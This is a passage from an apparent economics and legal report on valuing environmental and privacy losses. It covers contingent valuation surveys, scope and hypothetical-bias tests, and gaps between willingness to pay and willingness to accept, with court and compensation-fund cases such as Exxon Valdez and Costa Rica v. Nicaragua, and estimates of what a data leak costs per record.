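The other Atlanta experiment has become the most famous piece of evidence against contingent valuation. Migrating waterfowl die when they land on ponds of waste oil, and the survey asked what people would pay to have the ponds covered. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. (The spill experiment had the same problem. On the open question, people offered $129 for the small-spills plan and $81 for the plan that covered all spills.)

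Carson makes the good objection that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. People who care about the survival of the flock could reasonably give similar answers to all three, since the percentages are all small. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a mall with 1% and 10% of the population at stake, the difference in willingness to pay was sizeable and statistically significant.

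That defence works for birds, because people may care about the population as a whole, but it would not work for a data leak. Exposing 200,000 people's messages harms a hundred times as many people as exposing 2,000, whatever share of the country they make up. A survey that produced the same figure for both leaks would be useless for setting damages.

Economists now check whether survey answers reflect the size of a good by giving separate groups a smaller and a larger version of it, which is called a scope test. Carson's 1997 review found 30 such tests in which people would pay more for the larger version. Among the best were two large in-person surveys, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and one about the Kakadu Conservation Zone in Australia. In both, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger good. The critics were therefore wrong that survey answers are inevitably insensitive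 to scope.

But the test is easy to pass, because it requires the larger good to get a higher value without specifying how much higher. In one of the team's models, the averages for 20,000 and 200,000 birds were $59 and $71, and the team calculated that samples of about 700 would have made that gap statistically significant. The survey would then have passed, even though ten times as many birds were valued only 20% more. A survey that passes can also have other problems. In the unedited Kakadu data, according to Desvousges and colleagues, more than half of respondents accepted the highest price offered, so the mean there also depends on guesses about how much more they would have paid.

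Carson gives several reasons not to expect proportional answers. The thousandth bird may matter less than the first, and people may doubt that a government can deliver a very large project. These are fair points about what people want, but they imply that there is no single unit value, which makes them less helpful to anyone who needs one. In the bird survey, the value per household of saving one bird falls from 4 cents in the smallest version to 0.04 cents in the largest.

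Critics have proposed a stricter test, in which the value of one part of a good, plus the value of the rest to someone who already has that part, must equal the value of the whole. Carson replies that shoppers fail this test too, and cites an experiment in which students broke the rule with coffee and pizza. The test is also awkward to run, because respondents must imagine that they have already received and paid for the first part.

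Scope also affects value transfer. In the tests that Kaul and colleagues reviewed, transferred values missed the original study by about 40% on average. Suppose an analyst uses the $80 per household for 2,000 birds to value 200,000 birds, for which the original study found $88. If the analyst keeps the value at $80 per household, the error is only 9%. If the analyst scales it by the number of birds, it becomes $8,000, about 91 times the $88. The first error is small only because respondents ignored the number of birds. A small transfer error can therefore mean either that the values are stable or that both surveys share the same fault. If every survey doubled people's true willingness to pay, comparing the surveys with each other would not reveal it.

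### Promises and payments

Many economists' first objection to surveys is that respondents don't have to pay what they say they would. Researchers measure this "hypothetical bias" by asking one group what they would pay and making another group actually pay. A review by Murphy and colleagues, cited by Carson, found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 1.35, with a few very large outliers pulling up the mean. Penn and Hu's *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018) analysed 131 studies and found an almost twofold difference overall, according to Therapy Toronto's *Study suggests people overestimate what they're willing to pay when answering surveys*. Kanya (2019) found an overall effect size of 1.79 (interval 1.56 to 2.04) for studies reporting means, but warned that the hypothetical and real surveys often differed in more than whether people had to pay.

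A factor of two matters a great deal to whoever pays the damages, but it is smaller than the effect of switching from an open-ended question to a yes-or-no one in Atlanta, or of dropping the $1,000 price.

It is also the problem with the most promising remedies. Penn and Hu found that several techniques reduce the bias:

- "Cheap talk", a script that warns people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate.
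- Telling people that their answers will influence a real decision.
- Asking how certain they are afterwards, and treating an unsure yes as a no.
- Choice experiments, in which people pick between packages with different features and prices.

Auctions, which many researchers had trusted more, did little better than a simple referendum question. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, report strong evidence that the certainty question can remove the bias completely or overcorrect it. An analyst then has to choose how much certainty to require, and that choice also moves the total. Atozou (2020) notes that the reviews give mixed results on what causes the bias.

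Carson thinks most of these experiments are irrelevant because they repeatedly tell respondents that their answers have no consequences, while a good survey does the opposite. He cites a review he and colleagues did of 83 studies, with 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from what people spent on travel, housing or protection. The survey values averaged 0.89 times the others, with a median ratio of 0.75. He also concedes that published studies cluster at ratios that are either near one or very large, which suggests that researchers on both sides publish what they expected to find.

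This is decent evidence for beaches and fishing trips. But surveys matter most for non-use value, which can't be checked the same way because it doesn't show up in anyone's spending. The closest substitute is to compare a survey with a real vote. In the few US cases where researchers gave a survey almost the same wording as a ballot measure, the survey predicted the vote well, especially when they counted "don't know" as no. However, those measures mixed use and non-use value, and voters had heard a campaign about them, which is more preparation than most survey respondents get.

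### The panel, "hopeless" and the replies

In 1993 a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that well-run surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point" for assessing damages in court, including lost non-use value. To qualify, a survey should use in-person interviews by professionals, a rigorous sample and a scope test. Bateman adds that the panel also called for at least 1,000 respondents for a single yes-or-no question. The two Atlanta experiments, in which shoppers filled in the questionnaires themselves, would not have met several of these guidelines. Some guidelines matter less than others. For example, the panel wanted respondents to have a "would not vote" option, but *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1995) found that adding it changed neither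 the votes nor the values.

Almost 20 years later, Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called the method "hopeless". He named three lasting problems: hypothetical bias, the gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up, and insensitivity to scope. He expects the last to be among the hardest to fix. He believes that respondents often have no stable preferences about these goods and make up answers on the spot. He would give such surveys ["zero weight in public decision-making"] and instead have trustees estimate the cost of restoring the damaged habitat, or leave the matter to the political process.

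Carson, in the same journal issue, answers that refusing to run a survey amounts to valuing non-use losses at zero, which is almost never right. He also thinks restoration cost can be a badly misleading measure for large injuries, because it isn't directly tied to what the public lost. In an extreme case, using it would let someone destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and compensate with prairie in Nebraska. *From Hopeless to Curious* (2013), another reply to Hausman, argues only that dismissing the method is unwarranted and that much work remains. Hausman and Carson had both worked on the Valdez case, Hausman for Exxon and Carson as leader of the economic part of the government's damage assessment.

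Better survey design can make people notice the difference between a small good and a large one, and can remove much of the hypothetical bias, at least where a real payment exists to check against. A fixed convention, such as a yes-or-no question with the lower-bound average, would stop two analysts from getting $109 and $6,758 from the same answers. The convention would make figures comparable without making them correct. Better design has not produced a constant value per bird or a direct check on non-use values.

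Carson's broadest defence is that many of the remaining inconsistencies also appear in people's choices in real markets. That is a good reason not to hold surveys to a standard that real purchases don't meet, but it is little help to a judge, who has to choose one figure and make somebody pay it.

### Paying, accepting and who owns what

The gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is a different kind of problem. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies with 208 experiments, on goods from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. On average, people wanted 7.2 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. (The United Nations handbook attaches this factor of seven to preserving land, but it is the average over all the goods, and land was only an illustration.) The median ratio was 2.6, so a minority of very large gaps drives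 the average. The size depends strongly on the good:

| Type of good | Mean ratio, accept ÷ pay |
|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.4 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 2.0 |

The ratio is largest for the goods that most need surveys. Horowitz and McConnell also found that using real payments did not significantly reduce it, so hypothetical answers alone do not explain it. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) agrees on both points. It puts the overall ratio at 3.28, with 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety. It uses the logarithms of the ratios, which gives extreme cases less weight and may partly explain the drop from 7.2.

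The reviews disagree about whether giving people an incentive to answer truthfully narrows the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay. Horowitz and McConnell found larger ratios in experiments with such incentives, while Tunçel and Hammitt found significantly smaller ones. Tunçel and Hammitt also found smaller gaps in more recent studies and among people with experience of valuing the good, though few people will ever have such experience with goods like the privacy of their messages or the survival of a bird species.

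Some gap is to be expected, because a person can't pay more than they have but can demand any sum. A simple model shows how little this explains. Suppose someone's wellbeing is the logarithm of their income y, plus a fixed amount m if they have the good. The most they would pay, P, and the least they would accept, A, then satisfy

ln(y − P) + m = ln(y)

ln(y + A) = ln(y) + m

and solving both gives

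A ÷ P = 1 ÷ (1 − P ÷ y)

For someone who earns $40,000 and would pay $400, the ratio is 1.01. For it to reach 7, they would have to be willing to pay 86% of their income. Larger gaps therefore need another explanation. Carson mentions the lack of close substitutes, which the EPA also names, and psychologists' finding that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Under either explanation, the gap reflects people's actual preferences rather than a flaw in the survey.

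Better surveys cannot close such a gap, because the two questions depend on different assumptions about who owns the right. Suppose perfect surveys showed that each victim of the licensing-office leak would have paid $20 to keep their messages private and would have accepted $140 to have them published. For 100,000 victims, the total loss would be $2 million if the contractor had a right to publish the messages and $14 million if the messages belonged to the victims. Choosing between these totals requires deciding who held the right, which is a legal question.

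For harm that someone else has caused, the correct question is normally how much compensation people would accept, and Carson and the NOAA panel both say so. The panel nevertheless recommended asking how much people would pay, as the conservative choice. Doshi argues in *Making the Sale on Contingent Valuation* that this advice is often misplaced when the purpose is to calculate damages. The understatement from asking about payment and the overstatement from hypothetical bias are unrelated errors, so there is no reason to expect them to roughly cancel.

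Researchers who avoid accept questions usually do so because they expect people to name absurd sums, but the evidence for this is mixed. An earlier review by List and Gallet found more hypothetical bias in accept questions than in pay questions. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) found the opposite. Most of the studies it examined showed no bias or less than is typical for pay questions, and its own field experiment found no significant difference between hypothetical and real offers. That experiment used a container of honey, which is easy to replace. When people can't replace a good, many refuse to name a price. Horowitz and McConnell left out one survey about safety because 81% of respondents said they would not accept any sum, so an average could not be calculated.

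## What have courts and compensation funds done with disputed valuations?

A judge who has found someone liable usually has to put a price on the loss, which a survey respondent can refuse to do. Environmental cases provide the longest record of how judges do this. Courts have accepted for decades that a marsh is worth more than its timber and fish would sell for, but no defendant in the cases below paid a contested valuation in full.

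### How non-use value entered American law

The Superfund law of 1980 lets US public authorities, known as trustees, claim damages when hazardous substances injure natural resources. The Department of the Interior wrote rules for calculating those damages. Ten states, three environmental groups and several industry petitioners challenged the rules in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1989.

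Under the rules, a polluter owed either the cost of restoring the resource or the value of its lost uses, whichever was lower. The judges imagined a spill that kills a colony of fur seals. The value of the lost use would be the market price of the seals' pelts, about $15 each, so the polluter would owe little more than that even if restoring the colony cost far more.

The court struck down this "lesser-of" rule. According to *Natural Resource Damages* (2011), it also rejected the rules' second-class treatment of non-use values and their ranking of market prices above other valuation methods. The court called it "unreasonable to view market price as the exclusive factor" (quoted in *Critique of Contingent Valuation and Travel Cost Methods for Valuing Natural Resources*). It let trustees keep using surveys, so they could now claim for losses not reflected in market prices.

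The same decision also reduced the need for surveys by making restoration cost the preferred basic measure of damages. ELR's summary of the case, *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, explains that lost value then matters only for the period before restoration is complete. If a trustee can restore a marsh quickly, there is little lost value left to estimate by survey.

### Two spills and two surveys

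The Exxon Valdez ran aground a few months before that decision. For the government's claim, Carson's team asked households across the country what they would pay, as a one-time payment, for escort ships to prevent a second such spill. The median was about $31, or $2.8 billion across roughly 90 million households. Using the mean would have given a higher total. In 1991 Exxon settled the civil claims over natural resources for $900 million, about a third of the survey figure.

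No judge ruled on the survey, and the settlement is weak evidence of whether it was right. Suppose Exxon thought a court had a one-in-three chance of accepting the survey's $2.8 billion estimate and would otherwise award nothing. Its expected loss at trial would have been about $930 million, so settling for $900 million would have been reasonable. Exxon might also have paid $900 million if it was sure it would lose but expected the court to value the damage at much less than $2.8 billion.

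After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, another survey for the government estimated that US households would pay $17.2 billion to prevent similar injuries. BP's settlement for natural resources was worth up to $8.8 billion, about half as much. The trustees assessed the injuries to marshes, wildlife and recreation, planned restoration to make up for them, and tied the money to that work rather than discounting the survey figure. The two figures could both be accurate, because repairing or offsetting damage can cost less than people would give up to avoid it.

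### Compensation in hectares

Trustees who claim restoration still have to decide how much of it the polluter owes. Replanting the damaged marsh isn't enough, because the public goes without it while it recovers. The usual tool for this is habitat equivalency analysis, which compensates for the missing years with extra habitat:

hectares created × discounted services gained per hectare = hectares injured × discounted services lost per hectare

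"Services" here are a percentage of what a healthy hectare provides in a year, and discounting gives less weight to later years. The dollar value comes only at the end, from the cost of building the new habitat.

Suppose a spill destroys 100 hectares of marsh, which then recovers in a straight line. The polluter builds new marsh that starts working in the fifth year and lasts for 30 years. At a discount rate of 3%, the area owed depends on how fast the old marsh recovers and on how well the new one works:

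| | New marsh works as well as the old | New marsh works half as well |
|---|---|---|
| Old marsh recovers in 10 years | 29 hectares | 58 hectares |
| Old marsh recovers in 20 years | 50 hectares | 101 hectares |

The largest estimate is 3.5 times the smallest, even though nobody has disputed a dollar value. The method doesn't use a unit value, but people can still dispute quantity and duration. That is an improvement, because ecologists can measure whether a marsh has recovered. The method works only if a hectare of new habitat makes up for a hectare of the old, and it can't be used when nothing equivalent exists.

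### Six hectares in Costa Rica

This kind of reasoning competed directly with value transfer in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The facts and figures are in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), the International Court of Justice's first judgment on compensation for environmental damage. In 2010 and 2013 Nicaragua dug channels through a protected wetland in territory that turned out to be Costa Rica's, felling close to 300 trees and clearing 6.19 hectares. Both governments accepted that area and agreed that environmental damage calls for compensation. Costa Rica valued the lost goods and services at $2,823,112, which was 81 to 104 times Nicaragua's valuation of $27,034 to $34,987.

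Nicaragua proposed to pay what it would cost to protect an equivalent area until the damaged one recovered. It took the price from Costa Rica's own conservation scheme, which pays landowners up to $309 per hectare per year, and assumed a recovery time of 20 to 30 years.

Costa Rica's experts, from the environmental organisation Fundación Neotrópica, divided the loss into six services. They priced most of them with values from studies of other places. They then treated the first year's loss as if it recurred every year for 50 years, discounted at 4%:

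claim = first-year loss × (1 − 1.04^−50) ÷ 0.04 = first-year loss × 21.48

Nicaragua's experts also reworked this calculation, correcting what they considered its errors, and got $84,296. Most of the figures for each service appear in Dugard (2018), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, and subtracting them from the total gives the one for natural hazards:

| Service | Costa Rica's claim ($) | Nicaragua's correction ($) |
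|---|---|---|
| Soil formation and erosion control | 1,179,924 | not counted |
| Carbon storage and air quality | 937,509 | 47,778 |
| Standing timber | 462,490 | 30,175 |
| Protection from natural hazards | 184,582 | not counted |
| Biodiversity | 40,730 | 5,144 |
| Other raw materials | 17,877 | 1,200 |

Costa Rica made the same mistake in its three largest items, multiplying a one-time loss by 21.48. A tree can be felled and release its stored carbon only once. Of the roughly $14,982 per hectare that Costa Rica claimed for carbon in the first year, $14,955 was for the stock already in the vegetation and soil, and only $27 was for carbon the site would have absorbed that year. The soil figure is 21.48 times $54,926, the cost of replacing all the soil once. Costa Rica then claimed that $54,926 again as a restoration cost.

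Costa Rica's experts defended counting the timber loss repeatedly by arguing that the missing trees lower the value of the country's natural assets every year until they grow back. Guillaume (2018), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume*, replies that the compensation joins the country's assets once Nicaragua pays it, which offsets the loss.

Counting timber, stored carbon and soil only once reduces Costa Rica's claim from $2.8 million to about $365,000. The Court found no proof of lost hazard protection and too little evidence to determine a loss from the change of soil. Dropping those two items leaves about $125,000. Most of the hundredfold gap therefore came from counting the same items repeatedly and including two unproven losses, rather than from a deep disagreement about what nature is worth. The remaining difference between the two methods, $125,000 against $35,000, is less than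 fourfold, similar to the difference between the two question formats in the Atlanta oil spill survey.

The Court rejected Costa Rica's valuation because there was no clear evidence of the wetland's earlier condition and because different parts of an ecosystem recover at different speeds. It rejected Nicaragua's because paying a landowner to protect a forest offsets what the landowner gives up, which may have little to do with what the forest provides. The Court instead based its award on an "overall assessment" of the ecosystem as a whole, reasoning that most of the harm followed from the loss of the trees and that a wetland's services are closely linked.

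The court started from Nicaragua's corrected figure of $84,296 and found it too low on raw materials, biodiversity and future carbon absorption. It awarded $120,000 by fifteen votes to one, but did not explain how it arrived at the additional $35,704.

Costa Rica's figures show roughly how large the addition could have been. Accepting its full claims for raw materials and biodiversity would add about $52,000, and fifty years of lost carbon absorption, at its figure of $27 per hectare, would add about $1,700. On those figures, the most the Court could have awarded is about $138,000, unless it thought biodiversity was worth more than Costa Rica had claimed. The award is plausible because it falls about two-thirds of the way from $84,296 to that maximum, but readers have to do this calculation themselves.

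The Court assessed Costa Rica's expenses differently, by going through invoices for flights, satellite images and a dyke. It allowed $236,032.16, nearly twice its award for environmental damage. It also awarded $2,708.39 for restoring the wetland.

### The judges on the $120,000

The Court awarded damages even though the amount was uncertain. It relied on the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, in which the tribunal held that damages can be approximate if they rest on "just and reasonable inference" rather than guesswork. The judges who wrote separately disagreed about whether $120,000 met that standard.

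Guillaume found serious risks of error in both methods but accepted the sum as a reasonable approximation. He preferred Nicaragua's approach in principle, noting that the US Oil Pollution Act, the EU's Environmental Liability Directive and the UN commission for claims from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had all adopted it.

Judge Donoghue voted for the award "with some misgivings" because she thought it went beyond the evidence (*Separate opinion of Judge Donoghue*, 2018). Her own estimate was $70,000 to $75,000. She started from Nicaragua's $35,000, then added $5,000 to $10,000 for the slower recovery of mature forest and the wetland's protected status, and about $30,000 for the timber. She considered the market price of timber a fair stand-in for the value of the trees, which is debatable because, as Guillaume pointed out, nobody could legally have sold timber from a protected wetland.

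Dugard, the only judge to vote against the $120,000, called it "a mere token". He agreed that Costa Rica's claim was inflated but would have awarded considerably more than the Court did, to reflect the damage to the soil, the effect on the climate and the gravity of Nicaragua's conduct. He gave no figure. He also found it hard to believe that all of the Court's corrections were worth only $35,704, but Costa Rica's own numbers contradict him, at least on carbon absorption.

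Each side in a case before the Court may appoint an ad hoc judge if none of its nationals is on the bench. Nicaragua had appointed Guillaume and Costa Rica had appointed Dugard, so their disagreement is not very surprising. But the lowest estimate came from Donoghue, whom neither side had appointed.

Gevorgian (2018) warned in *Declaration of Judge Gevorgian* that an overall assessment could become punitive damages, which international law does not allow, unless the Court still requires the claimant to prove its losses. He also checked the studies behind Costa Rica's transferred values and found that one source used to value the wetland's raw materials was about tourism and fisheries on coral reefs in the Philippines.

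Judge Bhandari also thought the Court had not explained the amount (*Separate opinion of Judge Bhandari*, 2018). He wanted it to be more open about its discretion and, if the evidence cannot support a precise figure, to say that it is awarding a lump sum on grounds of fairness. He also wanted the law to move towards punitive damages for serious environmental harm. Combining the two seems risky, since nobody could tell how much of a lump sum without a breakdown was compensation and how much was punishment.

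### Why the oil-spill funds refuse formulas

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which governments set up to pay victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's share is not enough, avoid these arguments by refusing such claims. The policy began after a spill in the Baltic, when the Soviet Union claimed compensation for ecological damage using a formula in its legislation, the *metodika*, that based the damage on the quantity of oil collected. In response, the member states resolved unanimously in 1980 not to assess compensation by "an abstract quantification of damage calculated in accordance with theoretical models" (IOPC Funds, 2020).

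The Soviet Union had not joined the fund and could not claim from it. The Soviet claim still mattered to the fund because it competed with Sweden's for the limited sum that the shipowner had to pay. When the total is limited, a generous valuation of one claim leaves less for claimants with documented expenses. Suppose the limit is $10 million, coastal towns have spent $10 million on cleaning beaches, and a government adds a $10 million claim based on a formula. If everyone receives the same share of their claim, the towns get back only half of what they spent.

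Besides claims based on formulas, the IOPC Funds (2019) now reject those based on surveys of people's preferences, on the loss of environmental services and on the lost enjoyment of a beach. They reason that theoretical calculations bear no relation to costs anybody has incurred and do nothing to help the environment recover. They pay for clean-up, lost earnings and, as the 1992 conventions on tanker spills provide, reasonable measures to reinstate the environment. Under the IOPC Funds' *Claims information pack*, they also pay for studies that establish how bad the damage is and whether reinstatement is feasible.

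The rule makes payments predictable and lets the funds avoid arguments about means, medians or scope, but Italian courts did not accept it. After the tanker Patmos spilled oil off Sicily and Calabria in 1985, the Italian government claimed 20 billion lire (£8.7 million) for damage to the marine environment and later cut the claim to 5 billion. According to the IOPC Funds, the government produced no documents showing what the damage was or how it had calculated either sum.

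The fund and the court of first instance in Messina both rejected the claim. According to the IOPC Funds' summary, the court reasoned that the state had sovereignty over its coastal waters but did not own them, and that it had suffered no costs or lost profits. The appeal court disagreed. It held that the convention's definition of "pollution damage" was wide enough to include damage to the environment, and it appointed three experts to look for such damage (IOPC Funds, 1989).

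The appeal court eventually awarded 2.1 billion lire without explaining the figure. The IOPC Funds (1994) inferred that it came from an estimate of fish that never came into existence, plus damage to plankton and seabed life. Even with this award, all accepted claims totaled less than the shipowner's limit, so the fund owed nothing and had no right to appeal.

The Haven, another tanker, exploded and sank off Genoa in 1991. The fund argued that most of the claims had come too late, but the court dismissed its defences and upheld the state's claims, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. The court awarded 40 billion lire, roughly a third of the clean-up cost, for environmental damage that the clean-up had not repaired. The parties later settled. A fixed share of clean-up cost is easy to calculate, but it tends to rank harms in the wrong order. It would treat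 a spill in the open sea that nobody can clean up as almost harmless and a small spill on a tourist beach as a serious loss.

### Between the claim and nothing

Where both a claimant's figure and a result exist, they compare as follows:

| Case | Claimant's figure | Result | Result as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez | $2.8 billion (survey) | $0.9 billion, by settlement | 32% |
| Deepwater Horizon | $17.2 billion (survey) | up to $8.8 billion, by settlement | up to 51% |
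| Costa Rica v. Nicaragua | $2.8 million | $120,000 | 4% |
| Patmos | 5 billion lire | 2.1 billion lire | 42% |

Every result is between zero and the claimant's figure, but there is no standard discount for predicting the next one. The Patmos share drops to about 10% when the award is compared with the original 20 billion lire. The midpoint between Costa Rica's and Nicaragua's figures was about $1.4 million, almost twelve times the award, so the judges did not simply split the difference. Costa Rica's claim was so hard to defend that the Court based its award on Nicaragua's recalculation, so asking for too much may have reduced what Costa Rica received.

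The oil-spill funds are designed to treat losses with receipts much more favorably than losses without them. In Costa Rica's case, losses with receipts did only slightly better, because the Court allowed just 6% of the $3.8 million in expenses that the country claimed. It refused staff salaries that the government would have paid anyway, and costs with weak evidence or no clear link to the damage.

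Deepwater Horizon differs most from the other cases because its settlement came with a restoration programme, so the public can check whether the money achieved anything. Nobody can check the $120,000 or the 2.1 billion lire this way, because neither court said what each part of the sum was for.

A serious problem with paying only for restoration is that polluters can owe the least for the worst damage. If a spill kills half of a seabird colony, the polluter might pay $5 million to protect nesting sites until the birds recover. If it wipes out the only colony of a species, the colony can't be restored, and under the funds' rule the polluter would owe nothing for the birds. *Definition and valuation of compensable environmental damage* describes a trend towards compensating such losses in principle, however hard they are to quantify. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*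 records critics' objection that including non-market values can make damages arbitrary, and the Patmos award suggests that they have a point. But paying nothing values the loss at zero, as Carson objected to Hausman, which is surely wrong for an extinct species.

Under the same rule, the contractor responsible for the licensing office leak would pay for the engineers and the lost fees, and perhaps for some victims' therapy. Oddly, it would owe nothing for exposing the private messages of 100,000 people, because nobody can make the messages private again.

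## What is the loss of privacy worth?

Most people would say that a leak of private messages should cost more than nothing, but they would struggle to name a figure. Published figures for one exposed record run from 58 cents to $5,000, largely because they price different losses. A leak can cause at least four:

- Loss of control. The victim no longer decides who sees the data, even if nobody ever looks.
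- Anxiety. The victim worries about who has read it and what they might do.
- Later fraud. A thief uses the data to open a credit card or empty an account.
- Clean-up. The firm pays investigators and lawyers, notifies the victims and loses customers.

A leak can cause some of these losses without the others. A leaked card number invites fraud but embarrasses nobody, while a leaked therapy note is embarrassing but of little use for fraud. Someone who never hears of a leak loses control of their data but feels no anxiety about it. Only fraud and clean-up leave a record of money lost or spent, and a victim of fraud often can't tell which leak caused it. The average fraud loss can also be small. If one in a hundred people affected by a leak later loses $500, the average is $5 a person.

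### Gift cards at a shopping mall

Economists have mostly tried to measure the value of control. The best-known experiment is in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013). Research assistants stopped women entering two clothing stores near Pittsburgh and offered them a gift card for completing a short survey. The survey was a decoy, and the experiment measured whether each woman took home a $10 card whose purchases nobody would link to her name or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to it.

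Some women received one card and could swap it for the other. The rest simply chose between the two, with either card described first.

| Starting point | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Given the anonymous card | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
| Free choice, named card described first | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Given the named card | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

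Women who started with anonymity were five times as likely to end with it, though everyone had the same two options and standard theory predicts roughly the same share in every row. Differences in wealth can't explain the gap, because every woman ended up with either $10 and anonymity or $12 without it. Another group chose between a named $10 card and an anonymous $12 card, and 95.7% took the anonymous one, so the women seem to have understood the offer. The effect of description order is less certain (p = 0.056), but a damages award that depended on it would be hard to defend.

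The shares also give a minimum for the average dollar value of anonymity. Anyone who turned down $2 to give up anonymity valued it at $2 or more, so the average in the top row is at least 0.521 × $2, or $1.04. In the bottom row it is at least $0.19. The shares don't give a maximum, because nobody in the experiment faced a price above $2.

Both figures probably understate the loss from a leak. The women knew that only researchers would see the data. Anyone with a named card could use it for groceries and pay cash for anything embarrassing, whereas victims of a leak can't choose what is exposed.

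Acquisti and colleagues also quote the marketing professor Shane Frederick's suggestion that people selling their privacy may name high prices to show that their dignity is not for sale, while people buying it may name low ones because they object to having to pay. If he is right, both prices are partly protests, and neither measures harm very well. The researchers warn of a vicious circle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, sell their data more readily and end up with even less privacy. Damages based on willingness to pay might then fall with each leak.

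### Five dollars or eighty

*How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but wanted $80 a month to allow access to it. This ratio of 16 is well above the average of 10.4 that Horowitz and McConnell found for public and non-market goods. People also asked for significantly more when prompted to think of health data rather than demographic data.

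Both sums are monthly, so using them to price a leak requires an assumption about how long the loss lasts. Over a year, they come to $60 and $960 a person. If the loss is permanent and future years are discounted at 3%, they come to $2,000 and $32,000. Those permanent-loss totals are surely too high for an old shopping list, though perhaps not for a psychiatric diagnosis. How quickly the data goes stale may matter as much as the monthly value of privacy, and the survey answers don't establish how quickly that happens.

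The type of data and the country matter too. Prince and Wallsten (2020), in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?*, report that Germans wanted $15.43 a month to share their bank balance, and that people required the smallest payment for receiving advertisements. A bank balance is about as sensitive as ordinary data gets, yet its price is less than a fifth of Winegar and Sunstein's $80. The studies asked different people about different data, so both figures could be right, but an analyst looking for a single value of control can find respectable sources for very different figures.

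Older estimates also vary widely. Acquisti and colleagues cite one study that valued protection against errors, improper access and secondary use on websites at $30.49 to $44.62, and others that valued freedom from telemarketers at a few cents to slightly more than $30. In a 2002 survey, 82% of online shoppers said they would give personal data to a new shopping site for a chance to win $100.

In *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, Svirsky (2018) used an online experiment to test two explanations for the gap between high and low figures, and concluded that neither is enough. One is that people's behaviour shows how little they care about privacy, which would be a reason to dismiss the high figures. The other is that people don't know what they are giving away, which would be a reason to dismiss the low ones. Svirsky's result makes it less likely that informing people better or watching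 what they do will reveal the true value.

Some people also seem to object to others profiting from their data, apart from any concern about exposure. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes a reluctance to share data that the recipient will resell, and neither the number of parties with access nor the perceived risk explains it. If people do object to the profit itself, a company that sold chat logs as AI training data could cause a loss even if no human ever read them, and a count of exposed records would not include that loss.

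Using any of these figures for messages leaked by an AI agent transfers values to a very different situation. The participants were setting terms for a voluntary exchange with a known recipient, whereas the victims of a leak agreed to nothing and don't know who has the file. A German who would show a company her bank balance for $15.43 a month would presumably want more to post it online. On the other hand, a record in a leaked file of millions may never be read.

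### From 58 cents to $160 a record

The figures that journalists quote after a leak are usually estimates of the firm's clean-up costs. The most common source is an annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM publishes. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives a cost per record of $160 for customers' personal data, $178 for intellectual property and $115 for anonymized customer data. For Canada, IBM (2026) reports an average of CA$7.11 million and 28,500 records per breach, or about CA$250 a record.

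In the 2025 edition, the average breach cost $4.44 million:

| Cost to the firm | $ million |
|---|---|
| Detecting and investigating the breach | 1.47 |
| Lost business | 1.38 |
| Response, including legal costs, fines and credit monitoring | 1.20 |
| Notifying victims and regulators | 0.39 |

As a measure of social harm, the table's total leaves out victims' fraud losses, anxiety and loss of control. It also counts fines and lost business, which are not losses to society. A fine moves money from the firm to the government, and a customer who leaves takes their spending to a competitor. IBM cautions that the sample is not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

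The *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the telecoms company Verizon, instead used 191 claims that firms had made on their cyber insurance. As the news site Threatpost explains, analysts divided about $400 million in losses by about 700 million records and got 58 cents a record. Ponemon's figure at the time was $201, almost 350 times as much.

Verizon published the 58 cents mainly to show how poor such averages are. Its analysts then fitted a curve to the claims:

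| Records lost | Central estimate | Per record |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $67,480 | $67.48 |
| 100,000 | $474,600 | $4.75 |
| 1 million | $1,258,670 | $1.26 |
| 100 million | $8,852,540 | $0.09 |

These estimates follow a simple formula, roughly

cost = $3,600 × records^0.42

so ten times as many records cost only about 2.7 times as much. This makes sense, because a firm needs one forensic investigation and one set of lawyers whether it loses a thousand records or a million, and emailing the extra victims is cheap.

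A flat average hides this, because dividing total cost by total records lets the largest breaches dominate. Suppose nine firms each lose 1,000 records and a tenth loses 100 million, all at the costs in the table. Together they lose about $9.5 million and 100 million records, or 9.5 cents a record. At that rate, each small breach would cost $95 instead of $67,480. Conversely, an average taken only from small breaches overstates the cost of large ones. In its FAQ, IBM advises against using its per-record cost for breaches of millions of records, and its 2026 sample includes no breach larger than 115,380 records, according to the trade magazine Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

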